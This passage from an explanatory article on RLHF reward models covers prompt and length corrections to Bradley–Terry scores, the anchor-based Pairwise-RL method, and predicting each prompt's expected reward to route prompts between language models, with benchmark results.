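| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 89.7 | 43.8 | 29.5 | 36.6 | 3.09 |
| Prompt correction alone | 74.0 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 38.5 | 2.98 |
| ODIN alone | 85.2 | 42.3 | 29.8 | 39.4 | 3.12 |
| ODIN plus prompt correction | 89.1 | 45.6 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 3.21 |
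| Joint correction of length and prompt | 88.2 | 45.9 | 31.6 | 38.8 | 3.67 |

The prompt correction alone had mixed effects. It improved reading and TruthfulQA scores but slightly lowered the MT-Bench score. It also lowered the reward model's accuracy on chat pairs by almost 16 points, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Most of the gains came from combining it with a correction for length. The method was meant to fix language models' failure to write in the format the user asked for, which these benchmarks don't measure. The evidence on that is a smaller difference in average scores between formats and a set of examples like the advertising one.

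### Replacing the score with a comparison

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, go further and avoid single-response scores. They argue that scores learned from comparisons are poorly calibrated across prompts, so the size of a reward can mislead reinforcement learning. They base this on the form of the Bradley–Terry model and don't measure it.

Pairwise-RL gives each prompt a fixed anchor response. The reward for a new response is the probability that it beats the anchor, as predicted by a model that takes both responses as input. To cancel any preference for the first or second position, the method averages the model's predictions over both orders. A response identical to the anchor therefore gets exactly 0.5 on every prompt.

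If the probability that a response y beats the anchor y* were computed from ordinary scores, it would be σ(r(y) − r(y*)). The prompt offset cancels in the subtraction. The logistic function also gives little extra reward for improving a response that already clearly beats the anchor. Moving a response from equal with the anchor to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while moving it from four points above to five adds 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the language model hasn't yet clearly beaten the anchor.

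Xu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, on a 70-billion-parameter language model. The overall score on their internal tests rose from 50.9 to 52.3. On public benchmarks, scores rose from 84.3 to 86.7 for following instructions (IFEval) and from 52.1 to 55.1 for graduate-level science questions, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 for coding (LiveCodeBench). The gains can't be credited to the removal of prompt offsets alone, because the pairwise model also predicted preferences more accurately (69.5 percent against 65.8 percent on the company's own data) and the limit on easy wins changed the training as well.

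The anchor also brings the problem of levels back. As with the win rates in the first section, the meaning of a win probability depends on what the response is compared with. Xu and colleagues tested this on a smaller language model by drawing the anchors in different ways from the model they started with:

| How they chose each prompt's anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| One random response | 39.2 |
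| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Consistently bad anchors worked better than random ones. The paper attributes this to stability, since a single random response may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, which changes what the reward means. The differences are small and are reported without error estimates, but results also worsened as the anchors' win rates varied more from prompt to prompt.

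### Predicting a prompt's level in advance

Some uses depend on the prompt-level part. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) predict the average score that a language model's responses to a prompt would get, before the model has written any. A developer who offers several language models can use these predictions to send each prompt to the model with the best value.

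The researchers sampled 32 responses from each of five language models to 4,000 prompts about coding, mathematics, instructions and general chat. For each of three reward models, they averaged the scores for each prompt and fitted a linear model to predict that average from a numerical summary of the prompt's text. They note that the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine these averages, because the reward models learned only from comparisons. Even so, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation in the averages on new prompts for one reward model and 22 to 45 percent for the other two.

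The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reward models see many prompts with few responses each, which may push them towards a single scale, and some responses, such as refusals, may score low whatever the prompt. Part of the predictability comes from differences between the four types of prompt, and within some types the predictions were no better than guessing the average. Levels can also be predictable without being correct, as they would be if a reward model took a point off every response to a long prompt.

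The router picks the language model i with the highest value of

$$\widehat{\text{ER}}_i(x) - \lambda\,c(i),$$

where the first term is the predicted average score, c(i) is the cost of running the model and λ sets how much cost matters. For all three reward models, this gave a better trade-off between score and cost than sending every prompt to the same language model, and it did about as well as a more complex router.

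The router's choice doesn't need correct levels, because an offset shared by all the language models' responses to a prompt shifts every predicted score equally. The offset matters when the developer fits a separate predictor for each language model, because any part of it that the prompt's text can't predict adds noise to the fit. If the developer fits all the predictors on the same prompts, this kind of linear fit gives them identical errors from the offset, which cancel when the router compares the predicted scores. If the developer adds a new language model and fits its predictor on different prompts, the errors no longer cancel, and the new model may look better or worse than it is.

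A router that compared its predictions with a fixed threshold, for instance to pass a prompt to a person when no language model is likely to answer it well, would need score levels that are correct as well as predictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also tested their router on multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. There the predicted average reward is the predicted chance of a right answer, so a threshold of 0.8 would mean the same thing on every question.
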